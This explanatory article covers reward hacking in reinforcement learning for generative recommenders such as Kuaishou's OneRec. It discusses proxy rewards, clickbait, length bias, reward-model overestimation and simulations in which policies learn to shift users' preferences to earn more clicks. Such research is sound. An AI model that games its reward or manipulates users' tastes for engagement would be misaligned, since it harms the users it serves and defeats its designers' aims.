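# Reward hacking in recommender reinforcement learning: how policies exploit click-based and composite rewards, and how well the controls work

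## How a generative recommender is trained on user feedback

A recommender system picks the items (videos, products, songs, news stories) that a website or app shows to each user. It uses the past behaviour of that user and others to predict what the user will want. Generative recommenders, a newer kind, write out the identifier of the recommended item token by token, much as a chatbot writes a sentence. Developers first train the model to imitate past choices and then, increasingly, apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that score well. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this second stage as standard practice and lists examples from Kuaishou, Taobao, JD and Pinterest. The reward usually comes from user behaviour such as clicks, seconds watched and purchases.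 Because this behaviour is only a proxy for what developers want, a model can get better at earning the reward without getting better at recommending, which researchers call reward hacking.

### From ranking a list to writing an identifier

Large platforms have long built their recommenders as cascades. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual three stages at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou and elsewhere. Retrieval (also called recall) selects a set of candidates from the catalogue, pre-ranking narrows that set, and a ranking model orders what remains. This saves time, but a later stage cannot recover an item that an earlier one dropped. Most models in a cascade are what *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls discriminative, meaning that they score each pair of user and item, then sort a fixed list of candidates by score.

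A generative recommender generates an item's identifier from the user's history instead of sorting a list of candidates. Some platforms use it to replace the whole cascade, and others use it as the retrieval stage, where it passes hundreds of candidates to an ordinary ranker.

Kuaishou has billions of videos, too many for each to have its own token in the model's vocabulary. Developers therefore give each video a semantic ID, a short sequence of tokens from a much smaller vocabulary. Deng and colleagues start with a vector that represents each video's content. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 8,192 groups, and the number of a video's group becomes its first token. The algorithm then subtracts the group's centre from each vector, clusters the remainders into another 8,192 groups to get the second token, and repeats this step for the third. Similar videos tend to share their first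 tokens, so what the model learns about one also applies to the others.

Three tokens with 8,192 possible values each allow about 550 billion combinations, most of which correspond to no item. Developers have not settled on the best way to build these IDs. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) compared designs under one experimental set-up and found that longer IDs and larger models did not always help, and that no design scored best on every measure of how well similar items are kept close together.

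The model gives an item a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Here x is the user's history and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of the item's ID. If the three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the item's probability is their product, 0.12. For a given user, the recommender therefore defines a probability distribution over items, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy.

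The system uses beam search to generate a list from this distribution. It keeps the B most probable first tokens, extends each with possible second tokens, keeps the B most probable pairs, and extends those in turn. The result is roughly the B most probable items. Chen and colleagues restrict the search to IDs that exist. Without that restriction, the model can produce an invalid output, an ID that matches no real item.

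### Learning from logged choices

Training starts with examples from the platform's log, each of which pairs a user's history with an item the user went on to choose. It adjusts the model's parameters to make that item's tokens more probable. The loss is the sum of −log P over the tokens, so the item above, with its probability of 0.12, has a loss of 2.12, and a perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. In Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), a model with 0.9 billion parameters converged after about 100 billion such examples.

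Developers test the model on a held-out part of the log. The hit rate (HR@K or hit@K) is the share of test cases in which the item the user chose next is among the top K recommendations. NDCG@K is also higher when that item ranks nearer the top. With one correct item per test case, it equals 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1 for first place and 0.5 for third. By convention, it is 0 if the item ranks below place K.

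An A/B test uses live traffic instead of logged data, comparing users served by the new system with users served by the old one. The OneRec team ran one for a week on 5% of the traffic in Kuaishou's two main feeds. The model's own top results performed only as well as the old cascade. When a second model chose among its candidates, time spent in the app rose by 0.54% in one feed and 1.24% in the other. The team considers a change of 0.1% statistically significant on this platform.

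Supervised training of this kind can only teach the model to imitate the log, which partly reflects the old recommender's choices. Users can react only to items they were shown, which distorts the log in a way called exposure bias. If the old system never showed a video to people like this user, that video cannot appear as the correct answer, even if they would have enjoyed it. The OneRec team added reinforcement learning because a model that fits the items exposed by the traditional system cannot exceed that system's limits. The log also provides little information about preference, because each example is used to make one item more likely without comparing it with items the user never saw.

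### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning the model trains on items that it proposes itself. One round goes like this:

1. The current policy generates a group of items for one user, by beam search or by random sampling.
2. A fixed rule or a reward model gives each item a reward.
3. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each item scored than the average of its group.
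4. The algorithm updates the policy, making items with positive advantages more probable and items with negative advantages less so.

Each round of training starts from the policy the previous round produced. Kuaishou trains OneRec this way while continuing supervised training. It picks 1% of the users in the training stream, generates 512 items for each, and sends the updated parameters to the servers that generate the items every 1,000 steps.

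Rewards come from either a matching rule or a reward model. Much academic work uses a matching rule, which rewards an item if its ID equals that of the next logged item. The OneRec systems use a reward model, trained on logged behaviour to predict how a user would respond to any item. Deng and colleagues explain that they need this model because a platform gets only one chance to show results for each request, so it never observes how the user would have responded to the alternatives.

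Both sources of reward depend on logged data. A matching rule rewards only items that the old system showed and the user chose. A reward model can score any item, but it was also trained on items that users were shown, so its scores for other items are extrapolations.

The most common way to compute advantages is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For an item i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

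Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four items have rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.235, so the advantages are about −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and +1.71. The update strongly raises the probability of the fourth item and lowers the probability of the other three.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters for reward hacking because it removes the scale of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.31, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.37 produce the same four advantages as rewards with gaps ten times as large. A lead of 0.05, which might be only error in the reward model, therefore moves the policy as much as a lead of 0.5.

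If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that user. Zhu, Di and colleagues (2026), in *From Interests to Semantic IDs*, point out that this happens under a matching rule whenever the group doesn't contain the logged item, which is common with large catalogues. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) attributes the problem to the finite number of samples, because even a reasonable generator produced by supervised training may not reach the right ID in a small group. With groups of 16, Chen and colleagues found that the logged item appeared for 42% of training cases on their most favourable dataset and 11% on their least favourable. Those catalogues held fewer than 20,000 items.

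### PPO, DPO and the KL penalty

GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that OpenAI researchers introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017). PPO computes advantages using a learned value function, which estimates how much reward to expect. For language models, this usually requires a second network about as large as the policy. GRPO, developed at DeepSeek, avoids the second network by using the group average instead. It keeps PPO's other main device, clipping, which limits the benefit of changing an output's probability. Once the ratio of a favoured output's new probability to its old one passes a limit such as 1.2, raising it further does not improve the training objective. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result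 gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. OneRec's variant of GRPO, ECPO, adds an earlier clip for items with negative advantages, because the team found that large ratios for these items could destabilise training.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains a policy without a reinforcement learning loop. It takes pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the policy to widen the gap between their probabilities, measured relative to a frozen reference model. When people label the pairs, as they do for chatbots, DPO needs no separate reward model. Recommenders rarely have such labels, so Deng and colleagues used a reward model to create the pairs. They generated 128 candidate lists per user, scored them all, and paired the highest-scoring list with the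 lowest. In an A/B test on 1% of Kuaishou's main traffic, total watch time rose 1.68% over the cascade, compared with 1.21% for the same model without this step. DPO used this way is as exposed to reward-model errors as GRPO, perhaps more so, because the highest of 128 scores is more likely to be an overestimate.

A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and training then maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from a reference policy, usually the supervised model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It holds the policy to the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring outputs. The exact solution of the penalised problem shows what β does:

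π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose two items start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher. The higher-reward item ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.01.

Language-model developers rely on the penalty as a safeguard, but it is weak or absent in much of recommendation. DeepSeek's researchers set its weight, β, to 0.04 for mathematics. According to Chen and colleagues, published recommenders built on semantic IDs use 0.001 if they keep the penalty at all. The OneRec team removed it and relied on the supervised loss to limit how far the model changes. The penalty is also estimated only on the sampled items, so it does little to protect the rest of the catalogue.

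### Why recommendation has no answer key

GRPO came from mathematics, where the correct answer is the same for every user and a program can compare a model's final answer with it. But checking only the final answer encourages models to guess it or fabricate the reasoning, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language and multimodal models.

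Recommendation has one similarly reliable check, which is whether an ID names a real item. *Reasoning over Semantic IDs Enhances Generative Recommendation* (2026) includes this check in its reward, along with a score that rises with the number of tokens matching the logged item. The match score is much less reliable because a user's history is compatible with several good next items, and the log records only one. All users also choose from the same catalogue, so an item that counts as wrong for one user is often the logged choice of a similar user.

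Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on logged choices from five sets of Amazon reviews, then applied GRPO with a matching reward. On the office-products data, the top of the list improved, with NDCG@10 rising from 11.59% to 12.55%. But the longer list that a downstream ranker would receive got worse, with hit@500 falling from 52.84% to 47.69%.

The negative advantages caused the drop in hit@500. Training with only the positive advantages eliminated both the drop and the gain at the top, while training with only the negative ones lowered hit@500 by 19 to 21 points. With a reward of 1 for the logged item and 0 for everything else, the logged item in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the other fifteen gets −0.26, whether or not the user would have liked it. On the other four datasets, hit@500 fell by 0.04 to 1.5 points, so the size of the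 effect varies widely. Nobody has yet measured it under controlled conditions on an industrial catalogue.

A reward model eases this problem because it can assign rewards to items the user never chose. Those rewards are predictions, unlike a check of whether a mathematical answer is correct.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what its designers wanted it to stand for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the imperfect substitute used in training. Writing J for the total reward a policy can expect, the pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

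J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms earns 0, although their true rewards are 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the proxy leaves out the kitchen.

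Such omissions may be safe only when the set of possible policies is limited. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can be arbitrary probability distributions, as they are in recommenders, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that a definition that rules out nearly every proxy is not much help in telling good ones from bad, and proposes a test relative to a base policy. A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. For a recommender, the natural base policy is the supervised model. Watch time may track satisfaction quite well on the lists this model produces, but stop tracking it on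 the lists produced after reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues describe the same process as a shift of probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy while degrading the true objective.

These definitions require the true objective to get worse, but engineers use the term more loosely. In one experiment, the OneRec team rewarded the model for the predicted probability that a user would view a video. Drawing the training samples from the current policy instead of the pre-trained model raised that predicted probability by 5.61%, but time spent in the app rose by only 0.04%. The team called this "slight reward hacking" and attributed it to how the reward was defined. Because app time did not fall, this evidence does not meet the stricter definitions. The looser usage is still useful, because the first thing a developer can observe is often a reward that rises without improving the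 outcome it was meant to promote.

In a recommender the measured reward can come apart from its purpose in three places, and they call for different remedies.

The feedback signal can differ from what benefits the user. A click or a minute of watching accurately records what the user did, but the user may still regret it. Predicting clicks more accurately does not reduce this difference.

Another gap lies between the reward model's predictions and the signal it is trained to predict. Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance of a like for a video that nobody similar to this user has seen, when the real chance is 20%. A policy that recommends this video scores well in training but doesn't even get the predicted likes from real users. Better data would help, as would giving less weight to predictions that have little evidence behind them.

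Platforms combine predicted clicks, likes and watch time into one composite reward, using either fixed weights or a learned fusion score such as OneRec's P-Score. This reward can rise while one of its parts falls. If clicks and likes count equally, a policy that raises the click rate from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowers the like rate from 0.10 to 0.02 increases the total from 0.40 to 0.47, even though likes fall by four fifths. This can happen even when every prediction is accurate, because the weighting lets the gain in clicks outweigh the loss in likes.

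These gaps are hard for an outsider to tell apart. In the OneRec experiment, actual watch time rose by 0.79%, far less than the predicted viewing probability did. The team's explanation points to a poorly chosen signal, but a reward model that overrated the new policy's videos would have produced similar figures.

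## What clicks and watch time fail to measure

Even a complete and correct record of clicks and viewing time may not show whether a recommendation did the user any good. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their logs are identical, so a recommender that relies on the logs may next offer both of them an article on federal politics, which Alice is more likely to want than Bob is.

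A supervised model reproduces these ambiguities about as often as they occur in the log. Reinforcement learning can make them worse because it also favours items that earn a high reward for reasons unrelated to their value.

### Where the signals go wrong

Some clicks are accidents. Suppose 1,000 people see a video whose thumbnail sits where the thumb rests while scrolling. Thirty tap it on purpose and twenty by mistake, so its click rate is 5%. Another video gets forty taps, all deliberate, for a rate of 4%. A click reward scores the first video higher even though fewer people wanted to watch it. Accidental clicks do harm when some items attract more of them than others, but would do little if they fell equally on every item under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward.

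Clickbait attracts deliberate clicks by promising more than it delivers. If 12% of users open an article with a misleading headline and leave after five seconds, while 8% open an honest one and read for three minutes, the misleading article gets 50% more clicks. Rewarding time instead of clicks favors the honest article, which is read for a total of four hours per 1,000 users, compared with ten minutes for the misleading one. But misleading content can also increase watch time, as when a video promises a surprise at the end and has none.

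Kuaishou has a related problem with content farms, accounts that mass-produce repurposed and clipped videos of uneven quality. The *OneRec Technical Report* notes that these videos took up a significantly larger share of what users saw under the new recommender unless a filter removed them afterwards. The team then cut the reward for such videos whenever their share passed a chosen limit. Their exposure fell by 9.59% while watch time and time in the app stayed stable, which suggests that the original reward had promoted some videos that the platform didn't need to keep users engaged.

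Position bias arises because people notice items near the top of a list more often. A simple model treats the click rate as the chance that a user notices an item, multiplied by the chance that someone who has noticed it clicks. Say 90% of users notice the first item and 30% notice the fifth. An article clicked by 10% of those who notice it gets a click rate of 9% in first place, while one clicked by 20% gets 6% in fifth. Dividing each rate by the chance of noticing the item recovers the 10% and the 20%, if the platform has estimated those chances correctly.

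Watch time also favours long videos. Someone who watches all of a 20-second clip adds 20 seconds to the reward, while someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after one minute adds 60. Rewarding the share of the video watched overcorrects, because the clip then scores 100% and the long video 10%. Few ten-minute videos could match a short clip on that measure.

Platforms know each item's position and length, so they can try to correct for both. They have no similar record of whether a click was a mistake or whether the user regretted the time spent, so they have to ask users to find out.

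### What users say when asked

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Participants went through both sets in random order and reported, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it and how it made them feel.

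Users rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so higher engagement did not match users' stated preferences for political content. The political tweets it chose also expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and its choices overall were more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24).

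These differences in preference are small, and they don't show that ranking by engagement serves users badly in general. They suggest that the signal is roughly right on average but wrong for one kind of content. This can still be a problem for reinforcement learning, because a policy can shift probability towards the category where the signal overstates what users want, and a rating averaged over all content could hide the shift.

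Milli and colleagues simulated ranking by stated preference by keeping, from each user's roughly twenty tweets, the ten that the user most wanted to see. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A variant that broke ties against hostile tweets avoided much of this problem. The pool was very limited, since the engagement algorithm had picked about half of the twenty tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

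For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed and interviewed 20 young American adults to learn how people explain the difference between what they want and what they click on. The participants wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources rated unreliable by NewsGuard, a company that assesses news outlets. They blamed the ranking algorithm for prioritising engagement. The researchers then asked them to design a feed for an imaginary person, partly so that they would be less tempted to give respectable answers about themselves. Participants found these feeds more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement, and the feeds' sources were also rated higher for quality. But people may well prefer a feed they have made themselves. The study also cannot show how common the gap is, because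 the researchers excluded four people whose behaviour matched their wishes.

Platforms can't easily train on such answers instead. Milli and colleagues point out that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, whether through surveys or controls such as a "do not recommend" button. Engagement therefore remains the main target, but neither study tested what happens when a policy is trained to maximise it.

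### Kuaishou's experiment with a single reward

The OneRec team did test this, without asking users anything. The only reward was the predicted view-through rate, the same probability of viewing that led to the "slight reward hacking" described earlier. In another set of live tests, the team varied how many items the model generated when serving users and compared the model before and after reinforcement learning. The last three columns below give changes relative to Kuaishou's old system.

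| Items generated | Reinforcement learning | Predicted view-through rate | Watch time | Time in app | Video views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Before | 0.1978 | +1.62% | −0.10% | −4.18% |
| 32 | After | 0.2138 | +3.17% | +0.39% | −9.87% |
| 128 | Before | 0.2239 | +4.61% | +1.11% | −12.75% |
| 128 | After | 0.2387 | +5.22% | +1.49% | −15.06% |
| 512 | Before | 0.2444 | +6.32% | +1.66% | −15.54% |
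| 512 | After | 0.2494 | +5.88% | +1.75% | −13.88% |

With 32 items, watch time rose and the number of videos viewed fell, so the policy appears to have improved one measure at the expense of the other. Watch time per view went from about 6% above the old system to about 14% above it. This is what one would expect if the policy had moved towards recommending longer videos, although the figures don't include video length.

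The pattern reversed with 512 items. Reinforcement learning still raised the predicted view-through rate, but actual watch time fell slightly and views partly recovered, so training on this reward does not always reduce views.

Most of the fall in views also occurred without reinforcement learning. Before any was added, increasing the number of generated items from 32 to 512 deepened the fall from 4.18% to 15.54%. A likely explanation is that the system used similar predictions to choose which generated items to show, so a larger pool let it select more strongly for the same quantity. Consistent with this, the predicted view-through rate rose by 0.047 when the pool grew, but by at most 0.016 when the team added reinforcement learning. Looking for reward hacking only in the training stage would therefore miss the larger effect.

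It is unclear whether users lost anything. Video views also fall when someone watches one good documentary instead of five forgettable clips. The team treats views as a reference figure but warns that a large drop may mean poorer recommendations. It switched to the P-Score, under which watch time, time in the app and views all rose. The published table has no error margins, and some of its summary figures don't match its columns. For 32 items, the table lists a relative fall in views of 3.69%, but the columns imply about 5.9%.

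### A watch-time reward that allows for length

For the next version of the system, the team tried to design a reward that doesn't favor long videos. Their three-step method, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), compares the observed watch time of each viewing with that of the same user's earlier viewings of videos of similar length.

First, the system sorts videos into buckets by length. A video that lasts d seconds goes into bucket

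b = ⌊log_β(d + ε)⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, β sets how wide the buckets are, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents numerical trouble with very short videos. If β is 2, one bucket covers 16 to 32 seconds, the next 32 to 64, and so on. The buckets widen because long videos are rarer, and equal widths would leave too few of them in each bucket for a comparison.

Next, the system ranks the new viewing among the user's own. If the user watched for p seconds, the score is

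q = (past viewings in bucket b that lasted p seconds or less) / (all past viewings in bucket b)

Finally, the score becomes an advantage. The system sorts the scores of all the viewings in a training batch and finds the cut-off τ that separates the top quarter from the rest:

- A = +1 if q is above τ and the user gave no negative feedback
- A = −1 if the user gave explicit negative feedback, such as pressing "dislike"
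- A = 0 in all other cases

Suppose β is 2 and a user watches 30 seconds of a 40-second video, which belongs in the bucket for 32 to 64 seconds. The user has watched ten other videos from that bucket, for 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 26, 34 and 45 seconds. Eight of those viewings lasted 30 seconds or less, so q is 0.8. If the cut-off for the batch is 0.75, the advantage is +1. The same user then watches one minute of a ten-minute video. If only three of ten earlier viewings in that video's bucket lasted a minute or less, q is 0.3 and the advantage is 0. Raw watch time would have been higher for the ten-minute video, at 60 seconds against 30.

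The method compares watch time with the user's own history but takes the cut-off from the batch. In a batch where many people watched for unusually long, the cut-off might be 0.85, and the same 30 seconds would earn no reward. The team also skips GRPO's reward normalisation, arguing that its criteria for good and bad examples are already strict and that normalising could make training inconsistent.

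Some length bias remains within each bucket. A user who watches just over half of a 63-second video has watched for 33 seconds, as long as anyone can watch a 33-second video without replaying it. Narrower buckets would reduce the longer videos' advantage but leave fewer past viewings in each bucket for comparison.

The reward also captures very little dissatisfaction, because only explicit negative feedback counts against a video. A user who swipes away after one second produces an advantage of 0, the same as a user who watches with interest but falls just short of the cut-off.

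The score has a deeper limitation because it compares people with their own habits. If someone spends most evenings watching videos they later regret, a video they watch for longer than usual gets +1. The video with the promised surprise that never comes also gets +1 if enough people wait for it.

The OneRec team writes that rewards based on user feedback can avoid reward hacking. This is a fair claim about errors in a reward model, because the system observes watch time instead of predicting it, but it doesn't hold where watch time differs from benefit to users. Training on a reward made from watch time increased time in the app in live tests, but it could do so whether or not users were better off.

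The team names a different shortcoming, which is that its rules only assume a link between short-term watching and long-term value. It would like the model to optimise long-term value directly, but that goal brings a new risk if long-term value means engagement over weeks or months.

### Policies that change what users want

Over a long enough period, a recommender can raise engagement by changing users' tastes. If some tastes are easier to satisfy, a policy gains by encouraging them now and catering to them later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a policy exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

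They tested the idea on simulated readers of political news. At each of 30 steps, the recommender chose an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earned 1 point for a click. Each of the five user types had a set of click probabilities. A "strong left" user, for example, started with a 0.4 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.1 for the others. The simulation changed these probabilities by one rule: whenever left-wing or right-wing users saw an article from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on their own side's articles tended to rise, up to 0.75.

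A policy might exploit this rule because it can get more clicks that way. Showing the strong-left user 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the chance of a click on a left-wing article by 1.05, a figure chosen here for illustration. Showing eight right-wing articles first would then raise that chance from 0.40 to about 0.59. Those eight would get only 0.8 clicks on average, but the remaining 22 left-wing articles would get about 13, for a total of about 13.8.

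The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each possible action, and it learned much the same strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified whether the user was left-wing or right-wing. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side until the halfway point, and articles from the user's own side after that. Centrists instead got articles that matched their initial preferences. The recommender also used this strategy on simulated users it had not encountered in training.

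The experiment cannot show whether real users respond this way, because the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation. They based it on studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's opinions, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. The experiment does show that an algorithm will find such an effect if it exists and increases reward. The manipulative strategy earned similar rewards to a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this more worrying, because repeated training runs still settled on manipulation even though a harmless strategy was nearly as good.

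Their definition also covers changes that people might welcome. A music service would be tampering if it played someone a little jazz because they would probably come to love it. Separating harmful influence from harmless influence requires a standard for judging the change.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed two such standards: the user's initial preferences, and the "natural preferences" the user would have developed with a recommender that chose items at random. They judged the items each user picked by these standards and by the user's preferences at the time. In their simulation, users gradually adopted preferences that the available content made easy to satisfy. The researchers compared three policies: a myopic policy that maximised immediate engagement, a reinforcement learning policy that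 maximised engagement over the whole interaction, and a third that did the same but with both standards added to its objective.

| Policy | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with both standards added | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

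The ordinary reinforcement learning policy had easily the highest engagement, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by what users had wanted at the start. An engagement dashboard would not show that negative value.

Adding the two standards repaired most of the damage but reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that left it below the myopic policy's level and that a commercial platform would notice. The approach also requires an estimate of preferences that nobody can observe. The researchers estimated them with a user model trained on simulated logs. It ranked the policies correctly but overestimated the ordinary reinforcement learning policy's total across the three measures, putting it at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33.

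This set-up also favoured manipulation, because the researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, so shifting people towards those tastes increased the recommender's reward. They acknowledge that not all real settings have this property. Both standards are also debatable. Judging a recommender against users' initial preferences penalises it for helping them discover something new, and few users would consider a random feed natural.

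The reinforcement learning loop that trains OneRec gives a policy less incentive to behave like this, because it rewards each item only for the predicted response to that item, not for what the user does later. This removes the direct incentive to change users' tastes, but the policy could still change them. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the myopic policy also drew users towards one region of taste, though less strongly. A system that optimised long-term engagement would have the full incentive.

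*SimUSER* (2025) offers newer evidence on whether feeds change people. It used language models to simulate film viewers and had the recommender offer them only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, the simulated viewers tended to rate those genres higher. This may reflect what language models have learned about human behaviour more than how humans behave, and the researchers call for further validation.

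Field experiments provide stronger evidence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted some of their opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect.

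This asymmetry may explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no effect. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* explains that those experiments switched the algorithm off, so they could not show whether it had already shaped people's views. The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can change opinions while raising engagement. It doesn't show that the algorithm had learned to change opinions because doing so increased its reward, which is the claim behind user tampering. An algorithm that only predicts the next click could have the same effect by accident.

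Well-meant interventions can also cause lasting changes in behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a randomised campaign on a large short-video platform that was meant to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted short videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

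Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign revealed an existing taste for celebrity content. They say the recommender had shown some users too little of it to learn that they liked it, and recommended more once the campaign supplied the missing data. The platform's logs fit that explanation, but a taste acquired during the campaign would produce a similar pattern of exposure followed by more clicks. Either way, users whom the platform had encouraged to go to bed stayed up later, and a reward based on watch time would have counted that as a success.

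## How a policy exploits errors in a learned reward model

When a reward model predicts how users would respond to items they were never shown, some of its predictions are too high. The predicted reward doesn't distinguish an overrated item from a good one, so training makes the policy more likely to recommend both.

### Why predictions are unreliable outside the log

Reward models learn from a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of users and items. *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* (Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a study from Netflix and Stanford, used Amazon data on 695,762 books. The average user had rated about 14 of them, or roughly one in 48,000, so predictions about the rest are extrapolations.

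The items in the log are also a biased sample, because platforms mostly show people things they are likely to enjoy. Suppose a platform has shown a chess documentary only to chess players, and 80% of them watched it. The log contains no examples of other people ignoring it, so a reward model could easily predict a high viewing rate for everyone, even if only 5% of people who don't play chess would watch it. Chidambaram and colleagues note that users typically like the items missing from their histories less than the ones present, so a model that extrapolates from the log will tend to overestimate how much users like the missing items.

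They also point out that many generative recommenders learn about an item only from who interacted with it. Such a model has almost no information about an item that few people have seen. Content-based semantic IDs, like Kuaishou's, should reduce this problem because a new video shares tokens with familiar ones.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Even a reward model that is right on average overrates the items it ranks first. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) illustrates this with two ads that each have a true click rate of 50%. For each ad, the model independently predicts either 40% or 60%, with equal probability. If the system shows the ad with the higher prediction, that prediction is 60% three times out of four and 40% otherwise, so it averages 55%, five percentage points above the true rate.

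Fan and colleagues call this maximisation bias, and *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems* calls it the optimiser's curse. The bias grows with the number of candidates. If all items are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest prediction is on average 1.8 standard deviations too high with 16 items and 3.0 with 512.

Picking the item with the highest prediction can be worse than picking at random if the prediction errors are larger for some items than for others. If they were equally large for every item, it would only inflate the predictions. Predictions are usually least accurate for the items with the least data. Imagine that 20% of users like each of 100 well-known videos and 15% like each of 100 obscure ones. The model is right on average about both groups, but the standard deviation of its errors is 1 percentage point for the well-known videos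 and 5 points for the obscure ones. The highest prediction will average about 22.5% among the well-known videos and 27.5% among the obscure ones, so a system that picks the highest prediction will nearly always pick an obscure video. Compared with showing any of the well-known videos, this raises the predicted like rate but lowers the real one from 20% to 15%.

Advertising systems face the same conditions. Fan and colleagues' training data contain only ads that won earlier auctions, but their system has to choose from a much larger pool that includes ads nobody has seen. On a large real dataset, the average prediction for the selected ads was consistently more than 3% off unless the researchers corrected for this bias. That error is larger than many of the improvements that platforms look for in live tests.

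### What happened with language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept rising.

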